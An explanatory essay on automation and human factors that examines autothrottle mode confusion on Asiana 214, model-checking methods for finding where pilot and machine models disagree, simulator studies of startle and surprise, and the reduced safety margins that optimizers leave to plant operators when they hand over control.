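The name of the autothrottle's HOLD mode may mislead pilots. The motors are off in this mode, but a pilot who posts as Uplinker (2024) objected in *777 THR mode logic* that "hold" suggests the automation is actively maintaining something, as it does when a pilot holds a heading or an altitude. This is one pilot's opinion, but the word could reassure someone who glanced at it.

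At the NTSB's public meeting, board member Robert Sumwalt said an FAA test pilot had also misunderstood this feature on the similar Boeing 787, FlightGlobal reported. The head of 777 training at a large airline did not think it was widely known. Sumwalt concluded that the problem was the Asiana pilot's expectations, not his competence.

But the pilot flying had heard about the exception. A ground instructor at Asiana had run into it three times, called it an "anomaly" and warned his students, including this one. The training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise on wakeup showed the autothrottle rescuing a slow aircraft but not how HOLD could prevent that.

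Pilots seem to learn much of this on the job. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of the pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better training from Boeing on the autothrottle's modes and to review how the 777's automation controls speed.

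A false belief about the autothrottle also affects where a pilot looks. Bramble estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying at least 24. People tend to look where they expect to find something, and both men believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The pilot flying was also watching the approach lights beside the runway, which turn from white to red as an aircraft sinks below the correct path. He feared that four red lights would make him fail the training flight.

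He had also made it harder to feel the aircraft slowing. A pilot normally has to pull harder on the control column as speed falls, but he had not trimmed away the force after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds at approach speed, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. Bramble suggested that the habit of not trimming might have come from the Airbus A320, which the pilot had flown before and did not have to trim by hand.

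### Finding the point where two models disagree

Analysts can study mode confusion by writing two state machines, one for what the device does and one for what its user thinks it does. A state machine is a list of states with rules for which event moves the device from one state to another. Running the same events through both machines shows where they first differ.

A simplified version of the 777's autothrottle needs only three states:

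- **Speed mode (SPD):** the autothrottle moves the levers to hold the selected speed. Selecting FLCH SPD leads to thrust mode.
- **Thrust mode (THR):** the autothrottle sets the thrust for a climb or descent, and the autopilot holds the speed with the nose. Moving the levers by hand leads to HOLD.
- **HOLD:** the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Selecting speed mode leads back to SPD, and so does having the autopilot and both flight directors off. Low speed changes nothing.

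As far as his statements show, the pilot wrongly believed that moving the levers by hand overrode the autothrottle only temporarily, after which it would go back to holding the speed. He also wrongly believed that low speed would always bring the autothrottle back.

| Event on Asiana 214 | Actual autothrottle | The pilot's version |
|---|---|---|
| He selects speed mode during the descent | SPD | SPD |
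| He selects FLCH SPD | THR | THR |
| He disconnects the autopilot | THR | THR |
| He pulls the levers to idle | HOLD | SPD |
| The flight directors go off, but never both at once | HOLD | SPD |
| The speed falls below 124 knots | HOLD | SPD, with more thrust |

The two columns disagree from the moment the levers reach idle, with the aircraft still more than 1,000 feet up. Nobody knows exactly what the pilot thought the autothrottle was doing between selecting FLCH SPD and pulling the levers, so the thrust mode entries in his column are a guess, but they don't change when the columns start to disagree.

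The table leaves out the autopilot's share in controlling the speed, which explains why HOLD was harmless earlier in the approach. Automatic speed control depends on a combination of settings:

speed under automatic control = (autothrottle in SPD) or (autopilot engaged in FLCH SPD)

At 6,300 feet the autothrottle was in HOLD, but the autopilot was in FLCH SPD and still controlling airspeed. Once the pilot had disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the levers, neither system was controlling airspeed. He did not know that taking over the steering had also left him in control of the speed.

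Two versions of this method appeared in 2002. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann compared a model of the machine with a model of its user and also considered whether the display gives the user enough information. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used software that automatically tries every possible sequence of events, a technique called model checking.

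Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function that should have levelled the aircraft off. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself into a mode that flies the levelling-off curve. This switch disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the dial that sets the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into a plain climb with nothing armed to level the aircraft off. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the function had armed, and the mode switch had then disarmed it.

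Rushby assumed that a pilot would think of capture as something that stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. For the pilot's belief to match the machine, the following has to be true at every step:

capture armed in the pilot's model = (capture armed in the autopilot) or (autopilot flying the levelling-off curve)

The program searched for any sequence of events that breaks this rule and found the NASA crew's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Both sides of the rule are true when the capture function arms. They stay true as the aircraft nears the altitude, because the autopilot disarms capture but starts the levelling-off curve. When the pilot then selects a rate of climb, the right-hand side becomes false while the pilot still believes capture is armed.

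Rushby also used the program to test a repair proposed by Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had found the fault by reading through a formal description of the autopilot. Their repair kept capture armed until the aircraft holds its altitude. The program showed that this created a new fault, in which pressing the altitude-hold button would disarm capture without the pilot expecting it. Undoing that part of the repair exposed another disagreement, over what happens if a pilot presses the capture button again during the levelling-off. The program found no errors only after Rushby made the autopilot ignore that press. A designer working by hand could easily miss these later faults and stop at the first repair.

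Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, studied a driver interface and found 52 transitions at which it broke at least one of their rules for telling the driver what state the system is in. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with simulations to look for problems between pilots and automation early in the design. In principle, model checking applies to any device with a limited number of modes, including the control loops of a plant.

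The results depend on which beliefs the analyst tests. Rushby suggested taking the mental model from training materials. Asiana's 777 slides did not mention that HOLD disables wakeup, so a mental model based on them would probably have exposed the disagreement with the automation before anyone flew the approach.

The method is weaker at detecting the mistake that started the trouble on Asiana 214. When the pilot flying selected FLCH SPD, he was apparently right about the mode but had forgotten the altitude setting. A model containing only modes would not show this mistake. An analyst could add a variable for whether the selected altitude is above or below the aircraft, but would have to think of it first.

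Model checking also cannot show how often pilots will meet a disagreement, and Rushby acknowledged that it does not cover problems of recall and attention. He did model a pilot who sometimes forgets whether capture is armed, and found that an indicator light removes the errors if the pilot checks it before each action. But in that model the pilot looks and acts in the same instant. The captain in the NASA simulator turned the dial a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode, too soon for anyone to have read a light and reacted. Preventing that kind of error requires a change to the autopilot's logic.

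### How often does this happen?

Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts asked Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 200 pilots who responded, 180 described an event. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports the results, including an estimate of about three automation surprises per pilot per year.

In 90% of the events, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed. One event damaged an aircraft. If a pilot has three surprises a year and one in ten leads to an undesired state, that pilot will have about one reportable event every three years. This is a fairly small risk for any one pilot, but an airline with 3,000 pilots would have around 1,000 such events a year.

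The estimate is rough because the pilots volunteered, so those with a good story may have been more likely to answer, and because they were describing events from memory. More importantly, the survey counted only the surprises pilots noticed. During the minute or so when the Asiana crew believed the autothrottle was holding the speed, they were confused about the mode but not surprised. If the levers had moved forward for some other reason, the crew would have landed without knowing that anything had gone wrong. Mode confusion therefore probably happens more than three times a year, though the survey can't show how much more often.

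Simulator studies can reveal confusions that pilots do not report, because the researchers know what mode the aircraft is in. Among the 22 crews in the NASA study, researchers observed five departures from the assigned altitude. The Dutch survey fits Sarter and Woods's simulator work, in which crews seldom discovered a problem from the mode displays. Of the 176 pilots who answered the survey's question about how the surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% were warned by an alerting system, and 5% heard about it from the other pilot.

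Telling pilots to check the display more often may not be enough either, because a pilot can look at a mode label without taking in what it means. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eyes in a 2007 study, which De Boer and Dekker cite among several that found pilots "looking-but-not-seeing".

In 2013, an FAA working group considered better training worthwhile but did not expect it alone to eliminate errors with flight management systems, because the systems are complex. It also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and can be reluctant to step in. The problem has not gone away, and in 2022 RASG-PA, a group of regulators and airlines in the Americas, published *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* to remind crews to keep track of the mode.

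### Individual error or sensemaking?

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in the pilot's head. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that people come to trust a reliable system too much. The longer it works without a visible failure, the less they check it, so they miss the evidence when something does go wrong. In this explanation, the individual allocates attention less well than some ideal standard requires.

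Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field proposed a different explanation in 2016, based on sensemaking, the continual effort to fit observations to expectations. Pilots interpret each new cue through their current understanding of the situation and may disregard cues that do not fit. When the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, they are surprised and have to reframe, that is, find an explanation that fits the evidence better. On this account, attentive pilots can still go wrong because a mistaken understanding guides their attention.

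If pilots lose track of the automation because they trust it too much, airlines should concentrate on making them check it more. If the cause is a poor understanding of a complicated system, airlines should also look at how the system works and what its displays show. De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare the two explanations.

| Question to pilots | If overtrust is the cause | If sensemaking is right | Answers |
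|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust? | Considerable loss of trust | Trust need not change | 59% no change; 9% in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered it? | An alert or a colleague | Usually the pilot | 89% the pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness | Lack of knowledge about the system | 63% of events: system malfunction, among other causes |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers fit sensemaking on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Parasuraman and Manzey had written only that a single failure "may" reduce trust considerably, and 41% of the pilots did report some loss. The typical respondent had 7,500 flying hours, and so had long experience of automation working properly to weigh against one surprise. The answers about discovery are limited because pilots can hardly describe a surprise they never noticed.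 De Boer and Dekker also acknowledged that pilots might prefer to remember having solved the problem themselves.

The survey's results on causes are the most doubtful. Sensemaking implies that pilots would blame a lack of knowledge, but they listed "system malfunction" among the causes of 63% of the events. Because aircraft systems rarely break down, De Boer and Dekker inferred that the pilots had misunderstood a system that was working properly. This is plausible, and Asiana's ground instructor made the same mistake when he called a design feature an anomaly. But the survey did not check what happened in each event, so this interpretation assumes part of what the test was meant to show.

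The percentages also have different bases. The 63% is a share of the 180 events, while the paper's 12% for too much trust and 8% for poor awareness are shares of the 315 causes that pilots ticked. As shares of events, they are 21% and 14%. If the paper's 19% for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust about as often. For automation surprises in general, though, pilots rated lack of knowledge slightly higher, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

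The paper's statistical tests do not distinguish between the two explanations. They show that the answers about trust and discovery were not spread evenly across the available options, but neither explanation predicted an even spread.

Sidney Dekker had already favoured this kind of explanation in his 2009 *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board. He analysed the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam that February as an automation surprise and discussed the pilots' "buggy mental models", meaning a faulty understanding of how the automation works. Dekker and de Boer argue that words such as "complacency" explain nothing and only blame the operator.

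The NTSB used both kinds of explanation for Asiana 214. It attributed the poor monitoring of the speed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and the pilot's mode error to a faulty mental model. The two explanations are compatible, because the pilot flying relied on the autothrottle after misunderstanding how it worked, and so had little reason to watch the speed. He trusted it too much, but much of that trust came from his training and from an airline policy that encouraged using as much automation as possible.

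Neither explanation covers the last part of the approach as well. At about 200 feet the crew realized they were low and slow, so the mode display no longer mattered, but they did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet. Bramble said the investigators considered surprise as one reason for the delay, along with poor communication and confusion over who should make the decision, which each pilot thought was the other's job.

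## What do startle and surprise do to trained pilots?

Investigators attributed part of the first pull on the stick on Air France 447 to startle, and they considered surprise as one reason the crew of Asiana 214 was slow to start a go-around. Nobody could measure either reaction during the accidents, so researchers have tried to produce both in flight simulators, where they can give the same pilot the same emergency with and without warning. Pilots tend to use the two words interchangeably, but the reactions have different causes and run at different speeds.

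### How long does a startle last?

A startle begins as a reflex. The facial muscles start to move within about 14 milliseconds of a loud bang, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). The person blinks, tenses the neck and stops whatever they were doing. The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, makes a fast, rough judgement of threat. The cortex takes around 500 milliseconds to identify the noise, so the body reacts before the person knows what happened.

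If the noise turns out to be harmless, the reaction fades quickly. If the threat looks real, the body releases adrenaline and later cortisol, the heart and breathing speed up, and the stress lasts as long as the threat.

Estimates of how long performance suffers vary by task. Diarra and colleagues give about 3 seconds for basic movements, up to 10 for complex ones, and 30 to 60 for processing information. *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) cites older experiments by R. I. Thackray in which a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' tracking (the continuous small corrections that hand flying requires) for at least 30 seconds. On Air France 447, the sustained stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. An impairment of 30 seconds or more would have covered much of the time in which recovery was easiest.

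Under stress, people also find it harder to stick to a plan and are more easily drawn to whatever is loudest or brightest, whether or not it matters. This is a problem for a pilot who has to remember a procedure while several alarms are sounding.

People startle more strongly when they already feel tense or threatened, an effect psychologists call "fear-potentiated startle". Landman points out that this is why sudden shocks in films work best after a slow build-up. For *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (2016), Martin, Murray and colleagues had pilots fly the same missed approach, in which a crew gives up a landing and climbs away, once normally and once with an unexpected fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The sounds gave them no reason to change the plan, but about a third of them started the climb late.

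### Why does surprise take longer?

Surprise is a slower reaction to something a person cannot immediately explain. It interrupts what they are doing and makes them look for a cause. Diarra and colleagues report that the search takes longer the further the event is from what the person expected, and longer still if they have to revise those expectations. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) lists a slowing heart rate among the signs of surprise, whereas a startle speeds the heart up.

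Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) combined startle and surprise in one model in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*. The model builds on the idea of sensemaking and uses the term "frame" for a person's current understanding of a situation, including what to expect next and which actions fit. A 2013 incident near Brisbane, which Landman analyses, illustrates the model well.

A pilot perceives, interprets and acts in a continuous loop, and the pilot's current frame guides all three. The frame saves a lot of effort, because the pilot already knows where to look and what a reading means. For example, the crew of the Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane at night expected it to descend.

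A mismatch between an observation and the frame causes surprise only when it is large enough, so people can miss faint cues. The 737 started climbing because somebody had selected an autopilot mode by mistake. The crew noticed quickly and disconnected the mode.

**Reframing.** The person now has to make sense of the observation. They may decide that they misread something and keep the frame, add a detail to it, or replace it. People resist replacing a frame, so the model has a second threshold here. Later in the descent, the 737 began to roll left because its rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew blamed the autopilot again, since that explanation had just worked. They took 80 seconds to realize that the autopilot was off.

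A startle can cause stress, and so can a surprise, if the pilot realizes that the demands have suddenly grown and the old frame no longer works. Stress reduces working memory and makes it harder to switch between tasks or see how pieces of information fit together, and reframing depends on all of these. Stressed people also prefer familiar, simple explanations, which makes them more likely to pick a wrong frame and keep it.

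A pilot who has no frame that fits the situation loses what Landman calls "grip" on it and reacts to one thing after another without anticipating what comes next. Even a pilot who isn't frightened can get stuck by holding the wrong frame.

In two experiments, one in a simulator and one in flight, Landman misled people who were not pilots about which way their aircraft was banking. When they looked at the instrument that shows the horizon and tried to level the wings, some misread it because of this false expectation and steered the wrong way. They did so too quickly for startle to explain the error. The captain of Flash Airlines 604, which crashed in 2004, may have made the same mistake. He thought he was in a left turn, expressed surprise when the first officer told him the aircraft was turning right, and then rolled further right. Not all parties to the investigation accept this explanation.

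The model combines existing theories, and its accident cases support it only weakly, because nobody can observe a frame and almost any mistake looks like a wrong frame once the outcome is known. Experiments that manipulate what pilots expect are a better test.

### Emergencies that pilots had practised

Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether training prepares crews for emergencies that look different from those in training. They published the results in 2013, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarized them in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots first faced emergencies in a simulator as they had practiced them, and all responded correctly every time. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical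 errors.

Landman's review adds that the pilots took longer to respond to unannounced events, with a few taking exceptionally long, and had trouble recognizing an unexpected wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). Geven's explanation was that recognition is a separate skill, which routine drills do not exercise because everyone knows what is coming.

The contrast is striking, but surprise may not be the only cause. An emergency in an unfamiliar form is both less expected and harder to identify, and the researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. In a 2014 simulator study, Schroeder and colleagues misled pilots about what was coming and then stalled the aircraft on final approach. 78% of the pilots made errors in a recovery they had practised many times. The study had no comparison flight in which the pilots expected the stall, so it is unclear how many of those errors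 came from surprise.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman and colleagues made that comparison in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, each sat alone at the controls of a moving simulator that could reproduce a stall. After a briefing on the FAA's recovery steps, they practised recovering from four unusual attitudes and four stalls.

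Each pilot then flew the same stall twice. The simulator created a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the trim moved nose-up without any of the pilots noticing. In one run, the researchers had told the pilot that a stall would come at a landmark. In the other, they had said that practice was over and that the next part was about sensory illusions. Just before the stall, they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale mounted beside the throttles, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the displays. Half the pilots had the surprise first.

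The researchers checked the flight data against four parts of the recovery procedure.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when the stall surprised them |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before correcting the roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push enough, and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
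| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, pilots got 2.3 of the four steps right when they expected the stall and 1.0 when it surprised them. No pilot did better in the surprise run. The largest drop was in the most important step, pushing the nose down, which ends a stall.

All 20 pilots recovered safely in both runs, and they lost only about 190 feet more altitude when surprised. They took 4.1 seconds to first respond instead of 2.0, but part of this delay must come from looking away from the displays. The distraction may also have affected the four steps, since a pilot who looks up to find the aircraft already stalled has less time to do them in order. Half the pilots failed the third step even when they expected the stall, so the practice session had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that better-trained pilots might resist the effect.

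The pilots may have done worse because they had to reframe, rather than because they were frightened. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average rating of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and that of startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety hardly changed, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both runs. These results and some of the pilots' remarks fit the idea that surprise can harm performance without much extra stress. One pilot, for example, had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

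Other measurements fit the reframing explanation less well. The pilots' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more in the surprise run. Their answers about whether they had known immediately how to respond showed no statistically significant difference between the runs. If reframing was the obstacle, that difference should have been clearer. The experiment is good evidence that an unexpected stall leads to a worse recovery, but weaker evidence about the reason.

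### Startle and surprise in the same experiment

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the two reactions. They expected both to use up mental capacity, so they gave pilots a second task to measure how much was left. While flying a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, each of 26 professional pilots heard a series of ten digits, one every 2.5 seconds, and clicked a button once for an odd digit and twice for an even one. Flying took priority, so slower clicking meant the pilot had less spare capacity.

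Each pilot flew eight scenarios in varying order and afterwards rated their startle and surprise on questionnaires scored from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much longer the average pilot took to respond to a digit than when sitting on the runway.

| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure after take-off | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s |
| One flap fails to extend | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 s |
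| Cargo breaks loose and the nose pitches up | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 s |
| Bird strike sets off a false stall warning | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s |
| Main flight display goes black | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s |
| Lightning strike at night | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 s |

The scenarios differ in much more than startle and surprise. The pilots had to fight the controls in the top three, for example, which would slow anyone down. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for the scenario and for differences between pilots:

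slowdown in seconds = 0.065 + 0.049 × startle + 0.002 × surprise + scenario effect + pilot effect

The engine failure has a scenario effect of 0.257 compared with a normal take-off. For an average pilot, with ratings of 2.8 and 4.0, the formula gives about 0.46 seconds, which matches the table. Each extra point of startle adds 49 milliseconds, which is statistically significant, while each extra point of surprise adds 2 milliseconds, which is not.

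The results supported only half of the hypothesis. Startle was associated with slower processing, but surprise was not, and neither had a detectable effect on how many digits the pilots got right. The startle effect was modest. Going from the lowest startle rating to the highest added about 0.2 seconds, less than the engine failure added by itself.

How long pilots were slowed depended heavily on what they had to do next. After the lightning strike, the most startling of the eight events, they were clicking at nearly their normal speed again within seconds, since they had nothing to do. After the three events that needed manual flying, the slowdown lasted for the whole 28 seconds of the measurement.

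By contrast, a 2025 laboratory study by Schwartz, Deniel and Causse found that startle did not harm people's performance on a single mental task, and even improved it slightly when the task was hard. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can compensate for startle in a laboratory, where nothing threatens them, but not while controlling an aircraft.

Their own result is also a correlation. The pilots rated their startle after each flight, and one of the six statements on the questionnaire was about immediate stress or frustration. A pilot who had struggled with an event might well have agreed with that statement more strongly, so some of the correlation could come from poor performance raising the ratings.

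The lack of a surprise effect is weaker evidence against Landman's model than it seems. The surprise questionnaire measures whether pilots found the event unexpected, not whether they found it hard to explain. A pilot whose main display goes black may not have seen it coming at all, but knows at once what has happened and turns to the backup. In the model, performance suffers because pilots have to reframe the situation, which these events may hardly have required. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the events may have been too simple. The stall experiment also differed in that it measured whether pilots followed a procedure and deliberately gave them a false expectation.

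In the 2026 experiment, pilots with more flying hours slowed down less, with a correlation of about −0.6. Age had the same correlation, and the older pilots nearly always had more hours, so the data can't separate the effects of age and experience. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) pooled ratings from 89 airline pilots in four simulator studies and found no effect of flying hours on how startled, surprised or stressed they said they were. Pilots with a more anxious temperament reported more stress. Experienced pilots may react as strongly as others but cope better, though the two studies measured different things, so they can't establish this.

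### How often do pilots meet such events?

Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, surveyed 92 commercial, military and private pilots, of whom 95% had experienced startle or surprise in flight. Bird strikes and spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of which way the aircraft is pointing, caused the most stress, while system malfunctions, severe turbulence and automation surprises caused the most workload. This is roughly what one would expect if the effort in an automation surprise goes into working out what the system is doing.

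US incident reports mention surprise far more often than startle. Diarra and colleagues cite a count of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1994 to 2013, with 902 about surprise and 134 about startle. Only 37% of the startle reports involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so pilots seem to write "startled" when they mean surprised.

*Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* (Sharma and Ganuthula, 2026) searched 38,655 reports from the same system for words suggesting either reaction, and found them in 6.8%. Loss of control of the aircraft appeared in 7.1% of the flagged reports and 3.0% of the others. This doesn't show that startle causes loss of control, because the search terms included "panic", "froze" and "overwhelmed", which a pilot who had just lost control would be likely to use anyway. Fatigue was also more common in the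 flagged reports, at 4.2% against 2.3%. The reports are voluntary, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often such events happen per flight.

### What the simulators leave out

Pilots in a simulator experiment know that something will happen. They also know they are safe, and researchers cannot ethically convince them that they are in danger. As a result, startle ratings averaged only 3.3 out of 5 even for a lightning strike with a flash and thunder, and reached 4.3 out of 10 for the surprise stall. A real emergency is probably much more stressful, so the experiments may underestimate the effects of stress. Landman tries to compensate by adding distractions and simultaneous failures, which may make some scenarios harder than real flights.

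A researcher can also surprise a pilot with a given event only about once, so each person provides few measurements. The three main experiments had 18, 20 and 26 participants, enough to detect large effects but too few to show much about which pilots are vulnerable. The stall study excluded simulator instructors and anyone with air force, aerobatic or glider experience.

A stall is also an unusual emergency because it has a known recovery that pilots can memorize and must begin within seconds. Neither the stall study nor the digit study covered a crew of two trying to agree on what was wrong, and both measured reactions that lasted under a minute. Many problems that a plant operator might meet have no memorized recovery and take far longer to develop, and the experiments provide little evidence about how surprise affects people in those situations.

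### Surprise without an alarm

Unlike surprise, startle requires a sudden stimulus. Diarra and colleagues note that even the absence of something can surprise a pilot, as when thrust levers stay still although the pilot expects them to move.

Landman cites West Caribbean Airways 708, which crashed in 2005, as an example of a crew that went wrong without a severe startle. The crew switched on the anti-icing systems at an altitude where the engines could not supply them and still maintain performance. The aircraft gradually lost speed, but nobody noticed until it stalled. The crew first asked air traffic control for a lower altitude, without declaring an emergency. The disturbed airflow reduced engine power further, and the captain apparently concluded that the engines had failed. He kept the nose up despite the stall warnings and two callouts from the first officer, who had correctly identified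 the stall.

Plant operators can face both startling and surprising events. A compressor that trips with a bang, or a burst of alarms in a quiet control room, could startle an operator much as a disconnecting autopilot startles a pilot. But the colder water from Google's cooling system surprised its operators, presumably without startling them, and the first visible sign of Bainbridge's leaking tank could be just as undramatic.

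An alarm at least alerts the operator that the old explanation may be wrong. Without one, the operator has to notice the mismatch, and the first threshold in Landman's model matters more than the stress. A drift that is small compared with the normal variation in the readings may stay below that threshold for hours.

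## What does a plant operator inherit when an optimizer hands over?

An operator who takes over from an optimizer inherits the valve positions and setpoints from its last calculation. Optimizers usually keep a plant close to a limit, so the operator often starts with less margin than a person would have chosen. A drift that nobody notices for hours does more harm when the margin is small.

### Why optimizers settle on limits

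Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, describe how most MPC works in refineries and petrochemical plants. In each cycle, a linear program calculates the most profitable steady state within the limits, and then the controller plans a series of moves to take the plant there without upsetting it.

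The linear program assumes that each unit of change in an input is worth the same amount, however far the input has already moved. With two inputs, that gives

profit = c₁ · u₁ + c₂ · u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the changes in the inputs and c₁ and c₂ are the profit from one unit of each. The program predicts purities, temperatures and pressures in the same way, by adding up the effects of the inputs. Every variable has an upper and a lower limit.

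Boder's example is a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The operator adjusts two things, the temperature at the top and the flow to the reboiler, which heats the bottom. A hotter top lets out more product but also more impurity. More reboiler flow sends more vapour up the column and improves the separation, but too much vapour stops the liquid from running down and floods the column.

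Some invented numbers show where an optimizer would take such a column. Let T be the rise in top temperature from a cautious starting point, in degrees, and R the rise in reboiler flow, in tonnes per hour:

- extra profit in dollars per hour = 30T + 10R
- purity limit: 2T − R ≤ 4
- flooding limit: R ≤ 4
- lowest settings: T ≥ 0 and R ≥ 0

An operator running this column by hand might keep T between 1 and 2 and R between 1.5 and 2.5. From the middle of that region, an optimizer can raise the temperature and earn $30 for each degree until T reaches 3, where the product is barely pure enough. Each further tonne of reboiler flow then allows another half degree, so it earns $10 directly and $15 from the higher temperature. The gains stop when T and R are both 4 and the column is about to flood.

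| Operating point | T | R | Limits reached | Extra profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the region run by hand | 1.5 | 2 | None | $65 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | Lowest temperature, lowest flow | $0 |
| Corner | 2 | 0 | Purity, lowest flow | $60 |
| Corner | 0 | 4 | Flooding, lowest temperature | $40 |
| Corner the optimizer chooses | 4 | 4 | Purity, flooding | $160 |

The best point is normally a corner because a profit that rises steadily in one direction keeps rising until a limit stops it. If profit is constant along one edge of the region, every point on that edge may be equally good. Boder notes that some controllers use a quadratic program instead, and a curved profit function can peak inside the region.

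With two inputs the optimizer holds the plant at two limits at once, and with ten free inputs it normally holds it at ten. Elnawawi and colleagues write that a person would find it very difficult to run a plant at five or ten limits at once, so operators keep a larger margin from them.

The corner also makes a cautious move riskier. Suppose the operator takes over at T = 4 and R = 4, sees that the column is close to flooding, and cuts the reboiler flow by a tonne. The purity sum, 2T − R, rises from 4 to 5, which puts the product off specification. The operator should have lowered the temperature first. The same cut would have broken no limit anywhere in the region run by hand, so years of running the column there would not have taught the operator that the order matters.

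### How much margin is left?

Real readings fluctuate, so the target has to sit some way below the limit. As an illustration, take a pressure with a limit of 100 and a rule that keeps the target two standard deviations (a measure of spread) below it:

target = limit − 2 × standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 2 under manual control, the rule allows a target of 96. If an optimizer cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, the same rule allows a target of 99. The table assumes that the readings follow a normal distribution.

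| Who controls the pressure | Target | Standard deviation | Chance of being over 100 at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, at the old target | 96 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Optimizer | 99 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| Operator, at the optimizer's target | 99 | 2 | 31% |

The operator in the last row is as good as the one in the first. The risk is about 13 times higher only because the optimizer had already used up the margin that the operator's larger swings needed. If the operator is also out of practice and the standard deviation is 3, the risk is about 37% at 99 and still 9% at 96.

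This example is much simplified. The old swings may take a while to return, and may not return in full if the basic loops keep running. The limit may also be a quality specification, in which case exceeding it spoils product but endangers nobody. The operator could restore the old level of risk by moving the target back to 96, but first has to realize that the old margin is gone.

In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), Richard McCormick of the systems integrator Mick Automation says that MPC removes the operators' "safety cushion" and that they soon lose their feel for how far to move the inputs once MPC is out of service. This is one engineer's experience, not a measurement, but it matches what Bainbridge expected to happen to manual skill.

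### Where the valves and setpoints stop

MPC has typically run on its own server, outside the main control system, according to ABB Review's *Advancing System 800xA* (2014). If the server or its connection fails, each basic loop needs a rule for continuing without new setpoints, usually a change of mode. *Mode Structure* (Blevins, 2012) explains that a loop's mode determines the source of its setpoint and of its output, the signal that positions the valve.

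| Loop mode | What sets the setpoint | What positions the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Remote cascade | The optimizer's computer | The loop |
| Cascade | Another loop | The loop |
| Automatic | The operator | The loop |
| Manual | Nothing, since the loop isn't correcting | The operator |
| Remote output | Nothing, since the loop isn't correcting | The optimizer's computer |

Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes a field instrument with a built-in control loop. If the computer does not renew its setpoint within a preset time, the loop drops to a lower mode, which is called shedding. An engineer chooses in advance among eight kinds of shedding, which differ in the mode the loop drops to and whether it can return to its original mode.

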